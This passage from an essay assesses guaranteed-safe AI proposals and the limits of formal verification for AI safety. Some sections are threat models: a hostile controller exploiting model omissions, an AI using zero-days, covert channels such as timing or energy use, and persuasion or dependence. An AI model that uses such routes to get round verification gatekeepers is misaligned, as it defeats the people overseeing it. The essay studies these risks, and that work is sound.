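3. The chip restores the charge in every cell at regular intervals, so a few disturbances do no harm. But if enough of them occur between one restoration and the next, the bit in cell 2 flips.
4. The program now has a permission that nobody gave it.

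In a real chip the attacker repeatedly activates whole rows of cells, which explains the name. The engineer's proof is correct, because the program never wrote to cell 2. But the engineer assumed that only a write can change a cell, which is true in the diagram but not in the chip.

Rowhammer involves only known physics. Engineers understood electric charge long before they built memory chips, and they left the disturbance out of the diagram to keep it simple. An attacker doesn't need a theory of the effect and can try different access patterns to see which bits change.

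Omohundro considers Rowhammer an argument for more proof. In the comments on Dickson's essay, he wrote that the attack had become worse as manufacturers packed cells more tightly, and that attackers were defeating the fixes people had designed. He proposed a formal model of the electrical effect that would identify every dangerous pattern of access. AI could then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce one. This would stop Rowhammer, but not an attack that used an effect missing from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through their hardware.

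### A sticking valve

The water tank shows how much an omission can matter. The engineers proved that the risk of an overflow within 24 hours is at most 0.00048. Their proof relies on the premise that a tank with a high water level overflows in the next hour with probability at most 0.001. Suppose this figure assumes that the drain valve always opens on command, but the real valve sticks 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and the tank overflows whenever it sticks.

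In an hour that begins at high, the probability of an overflow is then up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099, about 11 times the figure in the model. The bound for the whole day should have been 24 × 0.02 × 0.01099, or about 0.0053. Every step of the original proof is still valid, and a proof checker would accept the certificate. But if the other figures are close to the truth, the real tank's risk of overflow is about five times the limit of 0.001.

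Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for such errors. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The tank's model goes wrong when the level is high and the valve sticks, which happens with probability at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 in any hour. Over 24 hours, this adds about 0.0048 to the proven 0.00048, which again gives about 0.0053.

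To keep the total within 0.001, the engineers would need to know that the model fails less often than about once in 46,000 hours (five years) of operation. The proof cannot supply this figure, so the engineers have to estimate it from tests and experience, and the guarantee is only as reliable as their estimate.

A hostile controller could make the estimate worthless. Suppose the valve sticks only when someone opens it immediately after closing it, and a well-behaved controller happens to do this 1 per cent of the time. A hostile controller could do it every time. The tank would then overflow as soon as the level became high, so the risk of an overflow within 24 hours would be about 37 per cent.

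### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in August 2024. He argued that formal verification was very unlikely to produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term, and he named five limits:

- Proofs apply to systems of symbols. Guarantees about physical behaviour will at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods.
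- Most of the threats that worry people are too complicated to model.
- Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
- AI will give little help with modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late.
- People cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one that a proof describes.

Dickson illustrated the difference between symbols and the world with the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had not proved that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce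 the chance of failure only from 50 to 40 per cent.

Dickson was equally sceptical about drones, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep on the ground unless they had a proof of safety. No drone came with a proof that it could not crash or hurt someone. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson reasoned that if it were remotely practical, examples would already exist. Their absence is good evidence that engineers found these proofs too hard or too expensive to produce by hand. It is weaker evidence about what engineers could prove with AI, and Omohundro replied that both the need for proofs and the tools for finding them were changing quickly.

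One commenter offered ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, as a counterexample. Researchers had published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had since adopted the system. Another commenter looked at the research and found that the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. ACAS X therefore shows that proofs about moving physical objects can be useful, but the proof does not provide the guarantee against crashes that Dickson said was missing.

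His main example of complexity was a machine that makes DNA to order. He argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to people was to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. By 2024, Google researchers had mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce more than a million petabytes.

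Dickson's argument about AI is less convincing. He noted that experts had already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems, and doubted that AI systems of human ability could solve them even with several orders of magnitude more work. But a thousandfold increase in expert work would be an enormous change. It would probably help least in biology, where progress often depends on slow experiments.

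In response to the problem of matching proofs to machines, Ammann suggested cryptographic methods that would tie a certificate to a particular system. She agreed that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

### Did Dickson attack the right claim?

Several supporters thought Dickson had criticised a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 paper. Martinez Suñe and Ammann both objected that the paper does not promise a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that even a 1 per cent limit would be of little interest for a DNA machine, because people would deliberately try to misuse it. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would require nearly as much modelling as one with 100 per cent, since both would need detailed simulations of the physical world.

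The tank shows that this is not always true. The engineers grouped the water levels into three and got a bound well below 1 per cent without simulating the water's movement. Getting a similar bound for viruses and human bodies depends on whether anyone can find an equally simple grouping for them.

David Manheim, who also works on AI risk, thought Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro was somewhat reasonable, though uncharitable. But he said Dickson had wrongly assumed that Dalrymple's approach was essentially the same. He objected particularly to the DNA example, because the 2024 paper mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that would not require simulating a human body.

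Manheim was right that the paper contains this modest proposal, but it also contains a much more ambitious one. In one of its examples, an AI would use a model of how molecular structure is related to disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence was below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote in 2023 that AI would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Omohundro later said they "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. Dickson may have misunderstood their intentions, but he was responding to what they had written.

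### What would engineers have to prove about a DNA machine?

The proposals for DNA machines need very different amounts of biology, and Omohundro's needs almost none. A biosafety board would digitally sign each sequence it approved, and the machine would make only sequences with a valid signature. Engineers would have to prove only that the electronics enforced this rule, even if someone tampered with them. Biologists would still decide which sequences were safe, and the proof would not catch their mistakes.

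Ammann would include a little more biology to check sequences that nobody has approved. A virus has to get into a human cell to infect a person. Modellers could therefore pair every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and calculate whether each pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, not a whole body. If none of the pairs could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone.

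This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. For proteins that might let a virus in, Ammann suggests building a collection of antibodies in advance and refusing to make any sequence for which no antibody would work. She says all this is too hard for current technology.

Her model answers Dickson's claim that one would have to simulate a whole body, at least for the question of whether a virus can infect people. But it would not cover every way DNA could cause harm. A virus that destroyed the world's wheat could kill a great many people without entering a human cell, and some toxins damage cells from the outside. Modellers could add rules for crops and toxins, but an AI trying to design a weapon would look for a danger they had not included.

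A model that covered every danger would have to include most of biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds said biologists could not identify about 40 per cent of human RNA, and the model would also have to include quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on what human cells are like, which researchers have to learn from observation.

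### Can a cautious model cover what its authors forgot?

Ammann's general answer to omissions is that a model can be cautious without being exact. A credal set can cover a fault nobody has thought of. Suppose the engineers don't know about the sticking valve but assume, as a precaution, that the drain may fail for any reason up to 3 per cent of the times it is needed. The bound for the day rises to about 0.015, so the design fails the check.

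The engineers then add a second drain with its own valve. If the two drains fail independently, both will fail at most 0.09 per cent of the time. The bound falls to about 24 × 0.02 × 0.0019 = 0.00091, which is within the limit. The proof now holds for valves that stick 1 per cent of the time, although the engineers still don't know that the valves stick.

But the independence of the valve failures is another assumption about the world. If both valves stick in cold weather, they may fail together 1 per cent of the time, and the bound should again be 0.0053. A hostile controller that knew how to jam one valve could probably jam the other.

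Supporters also rely on monitoring to catch errors in the model. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved a limit on the error, but Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real data differed from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

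A table-tennis robot can play a few bad shots before the monitor reacts without doing much harm. The tank's valve, however, would work normally for about seven months on average, and the first sign of trouble would be the flood. A backup controller would not help, because it would have to use the same valve.

The engineers could find the fault earlier by testing the valve while the water level was normal. The limit of 0.001 allows the valve to stick about once in 900 openings. If it opened 2,800 times in a row without sticking, they could be 95 per cent confident that it met this standard. At one opening a minute, the test would take about two days. This is a good way to find random faults, but it could miss one that appears only under conditions an attacker has chosen.

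Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods is easier to answer. In the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead, as long as the backup can always take over.

### Unknown software flaws and the cost of a model

Software should be one of the easiest parts of the world to model, because programs are already written in a formal language. But a commenter on Dickson's essay who was enthusiastic about proof-carrying code thought that undiscovered flaws limited what it could do. Programmers can prove that their code will never run two motors in opposite directions, and may eventually be able to prove that it always behaves as they intend. Proving that the code will never damage anything else is much harder. Apparently harmless requests could trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet, and the proof checker doesn't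 have the code for every server.

The reader who had asked how Dalrymple's world model would deal with computers wanted a very modest guarantee, that a screen would correctly show which program was running. An AI might defeat even this by using a zero-day, a flaw the defenders do not yet know about. The reader thought that if people had to verify all hardware and software, and verified computers were much more expensive than ordinary ones, this would be a clear argument against Dalrymple's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

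Another reader replied that the model would not have to include every zero-day. Developers could penalise the AI during training for any action that the model could not confidently rule out as exploiting one. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that were easier to verify. Developers would only have to prove that a particular action was very unlikely to exploit a flaw, not that the computer had no flaws. The first reader agreed that this seemed easier, but would be surprised if anyone soon managed it for an AI that did useful work. The second reader admitted that nobody knew how much such an AI could do, and noted that an object that does nothing would meet the safety requirement alone.

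The reply is a good answer to the question about zero-days, but it does not settle the argument about how burdensome the approach would be. Replacing software, or giving up the useful actions that a cautious model forbids, could be a far greater burden than writing the model, and neither reader estimated how much greater.

The cost should be lower for a single application. A battery controller might use only a few programs and send only a few kinds of command, so engineers could verify or replace all the software involved. ARIA's decision to build a separate model for each application therefore makes the plan more affordable. But Dalrymple was comparing the collider with a model of everything relevant to ending the acute risk period, and a cheap model of a battery system would not show that his comparison was right.

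### Machines, living things and societies

Omohundro argued that physics already provides a reliable foundation for world models. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the known laws describe everything in ordinary human experience. These laws apply at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive their models from these laws. They use different approximations for different problems and rely heavily on measurements. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the various forms of ice.

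In reply to a related objection, Omohundro argued that one can often prove useful facts about a system without simulating it in detail. For example, the total energy of an ideal spring never changes, which limits how far it can ever stretch. This is a good argument for simple models, but someone still has to know which effects a simple model can safely ignore. Engineers who knew the laws of physics still left Rowhammer out of their models, although it obeys all the known laws.

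People who build a system can change it to fit the model, for example by adding shielding, a second valve or a larger safety margin until the effects they have ignored are too small to matter. Omohundro stressed that he wanted to design systems that people could verify, rather than verify existing ones. Engineering models can also become much better, as they have for bridges. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail per decade.

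Omohundro suggested that Lean could check whether a bridge design follows the engineers' rules. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

A model of a built system can be good enough to protect against accidents if engineers understand the physics and have tested the parts. It can also be good enough to protect against a hostile AI if the AI can affect the system only in ways the model covers. For example, designers have much less to model if an AI can only send a battery one of five commands than if it can run any program on the battery's computer.

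Engineers cannot redesign people to fit a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe whichever ones occur. This may work for electricity demand, where the differences between millions of customers largely average out. Ammann thinks GS AI is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

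A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. She had already pointed out that under Dalrymple's proposal, the AI must prove its answer is the only correct one. It can then choose only whether to give that answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit. Another commenter proposed assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as the AI controls fewer than N bits in total. Nobody knows a safe value for N, and the AI might send extra information through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses. Requiring a single correct answer would also exclude most uses of AI, since few questions have only one acceptable answer.

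Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. They say the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible if the world were too complex to predict. But a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, whereas an attacker needs to find only one. An attacker can also learn by trial and error, as Rowhammer shows, and an AI's own understanding of people might not take a form that anyone else could check.

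Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing alone because other people can check the assumptions for mistakes, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

The importance of the in-principle claim therefore depends on the system. No proof can rule out every failure of a battery controller, but engineers can estimate and reduce the remaining risk, as they do for aircraft, so the claim has little practical importance there. Yudkowsky and Soares made the claim about a superintelligence, which might act on living things and whole societies. It is a serious objection for such a system because nobody has shown how to build a model of living things and societies that is both cautious enough to trust and precise enough to give a useful bound.

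## Can harm be specified precisely enough to check for it?

Even with a perfect world model, a correct proof doesn't ensure safety if it establishes the wrong property. Wi-Fi provided an example in 2017. A device that joins a network using WPA2, the usual security standard at the time, exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake kept the key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that nobody attacked it successfully for more than a decade, and Vanhoef's white paper on the subject adds that researchers had also proved the encryption method secure. Vanhoef and a colleague, Frank Piessens, still found a way to read the traffic.

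A device encrypts each packet by adding a stream of random-looking digits, which it generates from the key and a packet number. It must never use the same stream twice. Suppose the stream is 581 and the device adds it digit by digit, without carrying. An attacker who guesses that the first packet is 204 and sees it encrypted as 785 can subtract to find the stream. If the next packet uses the same stream and appears as 913, the attacker can subtract 581 digit by digit, without borrowing, and read 432.

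Devices normally avoid this by counting their packets. The count starts when the device installs the key, after the third message of the handshake. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again, so an attacker who blocks the reply can make the device reinstall the key and restart the count. The attacker never learns the key, and the 2005 theorem is still true, but nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the result as a total loss of privacy.

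Software with formal proofs can fail for similar reasons. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) mentions a 2017 study of verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. The study found bugs in the formal specifications and proofs, but none in the original descriptions of the protocols.

The missing Wi-Fi requirement, that no device may use the same packet number twice with the same key, is easy to state once someone has thought of it. Harm is harder to state formally, and people who have thought about it for years still do not agree on how to do it.

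### What engineers can already specify

Engineers can specify memory safety by requiring that every address a program reads or writes belongs to memory currently set aside for it. They can specify a voltage limit as 216 ≤ V(t) ≤ 253 at every time t. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such work as routine for automatic controllers, citing robots that avoid collisions and drones that stay within a safe region. These properties refer to quantities that a program or an instrument can measure.

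There is no accepted formal statement of what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens next. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably find out what a neural network believes. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar problems with requiring an AI never to lie or always to follow instructions.

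Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept. For example, they cannot formally define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, but they can require that a car never hits anything. They can also replace harm with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions, but a capable AI might then reduce admissions by making hospitals harder to reach. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

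Another option is to learn the specification from human behaviour. But someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or be afraid of lifts, and more observations of the same kind would not show which. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most data sources leave this sort of ambiguity even with infinite data.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades safety specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Dalrymple's plan does not need Level 7.

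### A property weaker than human values

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find a property Q somewhere between two extremes:

All the principles people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ the AI does not kill everyone

Each arrow means that whatever satisfies the left side also satisfies the right. Q can therefore leave out most of what people care about, as long as it is strong enough to rule out catastrophe. Dalrymple also wanted Q to guarantee some basic goods, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compared Q to law, which has reduced the worst behaviour by drawing fairly clear lines without defining a good life.

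He planned to give each condition in Q a maximum score of 0, for meeting it completely. An AI that had met every condition would have nothing more to gain.

The gap between the two extremes is enormous, so many properties might serve as Q. This is a good reason to think finding one is easier than formalising all human values. But the second arrow has to hold for every plan a powerful AI might come up with, including plans no human would think of.

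For Q, Dalrymple hoped to use work by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Scott Garrabrant on the boundaries of living things. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and senses, and a country has borders. People might be safe from an AI that left all the important boundaries intact, even if it knew nothing about their preferences. In a reply to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), Dalrymple called this "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

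Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into an environment E, a boundary B and an interior V, which he calls the viscera. For a person, V includes the brain, and B includes the senses and the muscles. Critch measures how much the environment affects the interior without going through the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a summary by Chris Lakin, calls this infiltration. In simplified form, it is:

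Infiltration = I(V next ; E now | V now, B now)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The formula measures how much the environment reveals about the interior's state a moment later, given the present state of the interior and the boundary.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shouts the result. The result reaches the listener's brain through the ears, so anyone who knew the exact state of the ears would learn nothing more about the brain from looking at the coin, and infiltration is 0. If a hidden device instead stimulated a neuron directly whenever the coin landed heads, looking at the coin would provide one bit of information about the brain that the senses did not, and infiltration would be 1 bit.

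The mathematics of boundaries is unfinished. Critch's version assumes a single clock for the whole world. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and Dalrymple (2024) discuss Garrabrant's wish to define boundaries without reference to time, and Dalrymple agrees that a single clock is inadequate.

### Persuasion and dependence

Critch's measure does not detect harmful persuasion. A swindler's words reach the victim through the ears, so infiltration is 0 no matter how much damage they do.

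Dalrymple therefore used a different test, based on a simplified model of a person in which information arrives through the senses and the person decides what to do. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict the person less accurately than a model that also allows influences to bypass the boundary. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, but a sound that damages the brain does, and a stimulus far outside normal human experience might too.

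In the comments on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a reader asked about seven cases, and Dalrymple gave his verdict on each:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
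| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advertisement | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe |

Dalrymple called advertising a weak point of the idea. It would allow advertisements that work in familiar ways, even though he thought familiar advertising was already "pretty bad". As one remedy, he suggested forbidding superhuman AI from communicating with people at all, with less capable AI systems blocking any action that someone could interpret as a message. This rule would permit an AI that controls batteries but not one that gives scientific advice.

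Economic dependence is at least as difficult. Suppose an AI gives a town free food for ten years, the local farms lose their customers and close, and then the AI stops and the town starves. By Dalrymple's verdicts, the gift probably does not pierce anyone's boundary, the loss of other food sources almost surely does not, and stopping is only the omission of a benefit, so probably no step counts as a violation.

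Dalrymple already accepted that boundaries were not enough and wanted to add a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food. Such a goal would protect the town, but the protection would come from the list of goals rather than the boundaries, and the list might leave out medicine or electricity.

Lakin also liked boundaries because they seemed to offer a way to respect people without referring to their preferences. Two examples suggest that this is difficult. A commenter pointed out that cells often let in viruses, just as they do nutrients, and could not see how to tell the two apart without considering what is good for the cell. Dalrymple gave the example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. An AI that protected every boundary would stop the operation, so it also needs a rule about consent. Critch hoped to supply one with "boundary protocols", but Dalrymple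 did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

Another commenter suspected that every precise definition of the boundary would fail in one of two ways. It might allow easily described ways to torture or kill someone without piercing the boundary. Or, if the boundary included a person's entire state, other people would cross it all the time, and the rule would amount to one about implied consent. A reader objected that the commenter had not shown this for every possible definition. That is fair, but supporters need a definition that avoids both problems, and the discussion did not produce one.

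Boundaries are most promising against direct physical attack, but an AI that could not use force would have a strong incentive to persuade people or make them dependent on it instead.

### Harm compared with what?

The ARIA thesis instead proposed limiting the harm an AI causes relative to what would have happened if it had done nothing. In the town whose farms closed after the AI began supplying its food, the result depends on what "nothing" means. On the day the AI stops supplying food, doing nothing means supplying no food, so stopping cannot count as harm. But the AI has caused a famine if the comparison is with a world in which it was never introduced, because the farms would still be open.

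The choice matters in ordinary engineering too. Suppose an AI controls the insulin pumps of 10,000 patients who would all become seriously ill without insulin. In a year, four of them suffer an injury. An older controller would have injured ten patients, but three of the four would have been unharmed under it. The engineers set a limit of one injury per 10,000 patients, and the verdict depends on what they count:

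| What the engineers count | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All injured patients | 4 | Fail |
| Injured patients who would have been unharmed with the pump switched off | 0 | Pass |
| Injured patients who would have been unharmed with the older controller | 3 | Fail |
| Additional injuries compared with the older controller | −6 | Pass |

Someone who thinks a machine should not injure one person to save another might choose the third row, while someone who wants as few injuries as possible would choose the fourth. The second row is useless here because any controller better than no insulin at all would pass.

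Comparison with doing nothing works better when doing nothing is safe and familiar, as when a DNA machine makes no DNA. In his thesis, Dalrymple used this comparison only for safety. He judged whether a demonstration had succeeded by comparing it with existing operations.

The second and third rows also require engineers to know what would have happened to the same patient in different circumstances. Nobody can observe this, so it has to come from the world model. Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has worked with others on formal definitions of harm and causation. These definitions can make the comparison precise, but people still have to choose the baseline.

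### Cheap proofs and bad specifications

Suppose a company's software causes 100 serious failures a year, 90 through coding mistakes and 10 through bad specifications or false assumptions about the world. If verification removes all the coding mistakes, bad specifications and false assumptions go from causing a tenth of the failures to causing all of them. If easy verification also leads the company to trust software with more important jobs, those failures may do more damage than before.

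Automation can also expose gaps in a specification that people used to fill without noticing. A programmer who knows what a program is for will usually write something sensible even if the specification is incomplete. An AI that is trying only to satisfy a proof checker may find a program that meets the specification but is useless.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

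Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to help turn what users mean into specifications that a computer can check. He uses two measures of quality. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, which GPT-4's specification accepts. To test completeness, one can change the result in various ways:

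- 2, 3, 5: rejected, because 5 is not in both lists
- 2, 2, 3: rejected, because 2 appears twice
- 2: accepted
- An empty list: accepted

The specification catches only two of the four mistakes. Requiring every common element to appear in the result would catch the other two. Lahiri reports that automated tests of this kind found this gap and several other errors that human reviewers had missed.

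AI can also find out what users mean by asking them. A request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one 2 or removing both. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, writes several versions of a program, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

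There are signs that this can also work on real software. In one test, specifications written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a large collection from Java projects. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that used AI-written specifications to find 249 bugs in 48 programs, 207 of them new. Its developers reported 89 of the bugs to the programs' maintainers, who confirmed 68.

These results are useful for software, but they do not bring us much closer to defining harm. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. TiCoder works because a developer can recognise the right answer in a short list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly look for cases where two proposed safety specifications conflict. It might well find the insulin pumps, but people would then give different answers. They might not know how to answer when the case is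 a complicated plan by a superhuman AI.

The objection from MIRI's 2016 question session, that nobody knew which properties an aligned system should have, therefore still stands.

ARIA's programme includes work on both parts of the problem. Ammann wants its tools to help people express requirements they know only partly or have never put into words. Other tools would help them audit a specification by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The company HASH leads this research, and its chief executive describes that role in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

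The programme is also studying how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. One approach uses mathematical rules for bargaining. Dalrymple warned in 2024 that a method for making AI meet any specification would be risky if the specification ignored some of the people it affected. Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

Suppose a hospital and a group of households must agree on how a grid controller balances the risk of blackouts against the price of electricity. Compared with no agreement, Plan A is worth 9 points to the hospital and 2 to the households, and Plan B is worth 5 to each. Adding the points favours Plan A, 11 to 10. Multiplying them, as the mathematician John Nash proposed, favours Plan B, 25 to 18. A verifier could prove that the controller follows either plan, but the hospital and households would first have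 to agree on whether to add or multiply.

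## Can the AI itself be verified, or only what it produces?

Once people have agreed on a specification, they could try to prove that the AI system itself, usually a large neural network, meets it, or they could check only what the system produces. Anyone can check proposed factors of RSA-896, for example, without trusting whoever found them. Dalrymple wanted to check only the output of the powerful AI in the secure facility. But that AI would produce controllers, which may themselves be neural networks, so his plan also depends on proving things about networks.

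### Bound propagation on a tiny network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or 0 if it is not. Suppose a network with two such neurons sets the speed of a pump that drains a tank. The water level x can be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres, and the pump will overheat if its speed ever exceeds 1.5. The network works as follows:

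- Neuron A outputs x.
- Neuron B outputs x − 1 if this is positive, and otherwise 0.
- The pump's speed is A − B.

A verifier checks the whole range of water levels at once, whereas an engineer who tested the network at a thousand levels would still miss those in between. If x is between 0 and 2, then A is between 0 and 2 and B is between 0 and 1, so A − B is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This method, called bound propagation, repeats the same arithmetic layer by layer in larger networks. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to rule out overheating, because it combines the highest value of A with the lowest value of B, which never occur at the same water level.

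The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the range into pieces:

| Water level | Highest A | Lowest B | Bound on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The pump's speed therefore never exceeds 1.5. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier can also save work by tracking how the neurons depend on the input. Here, B is never less than x − 1, so A − B is never more than x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the result without splitting.

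In a larger network, a verifier needs good rules of thumb for choosing where to split. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of every one would produce 2^784 pieces, or about 10^236. A bad choice, such as splitting the range from 0 to 1 again, wastes time but cannot produce a false bound. Dalrymple's plan relies on this protection against false bounds, because he wanted powerful AI to make such choices.

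### What have researchers proved about larger networks?

Kolly and Segerie wrote in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of the Open Agency Architecture, that the best methods could verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple (davidad) gave the example of VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, for which entrants in a verification competition had proved some robustness properties.

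A robustness property usually concerns small changes to a single input. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a cat. The verifier might prove that the label will stay the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1 per cent. This rules out one kind of attack on that photograph, but it does not show that the photograph is of a cat, and it does not apply to other photographs.

Such proofs are also hard to apply to language models. The models in LawZero's experiments had 8 to 32 billion parameters, about 60 to 230 times as many as VGG16. Moreover, a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning, so the answer ought to change. Omohundro agreed in 2025 that such proofs were unlikely to be a practical way to bound the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He said this was why his and Dalrymple's proposals put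 a gatekeeper between the network and the world.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that facts about a huge array of numbers would not reveal what a system was trying to do. Robustness proofs do not answer this objection, but Dalrymple thought there was no need to know the system's aims. He argued that safety depends on behaviour, so two networks that give the same output for every input are equally safe, whatever happens inside them. The exception is when an attacker can tamper with a network's internal numbers directly.

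This reply is right that a proof covering all of a network's behaviour would make its motives irrelevant. But such a proof would have to cover every situation the network might meet, which is far more than small variations on one photograph.

### Can understanding a network make the proof shorter?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well a network performs across all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 16,777,216 (64^4) possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

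Trying every input is a proof, but a very long one that took about 2^47, or 141 trillion, arithmetic operations for each network. It would be hopeless for a language model, which has about 10^4,699 possible inputs if it takes 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the networks found the largest number. Each network gives every number in the input a weight and then copies the number with the most weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1, and the order of the numbers hardly affects it. If the input is 12, 60, 5, 58, the 60 gets almost 12 times as much weight as the 58, and about 92 per cent of the total.

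This explanation makes a shorter proof possible. Instead of trying every input, the proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 ways to choose these. For everything else, including the order, the proof assumes the worst. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, which included the following:

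| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but with a cruder bound on the errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

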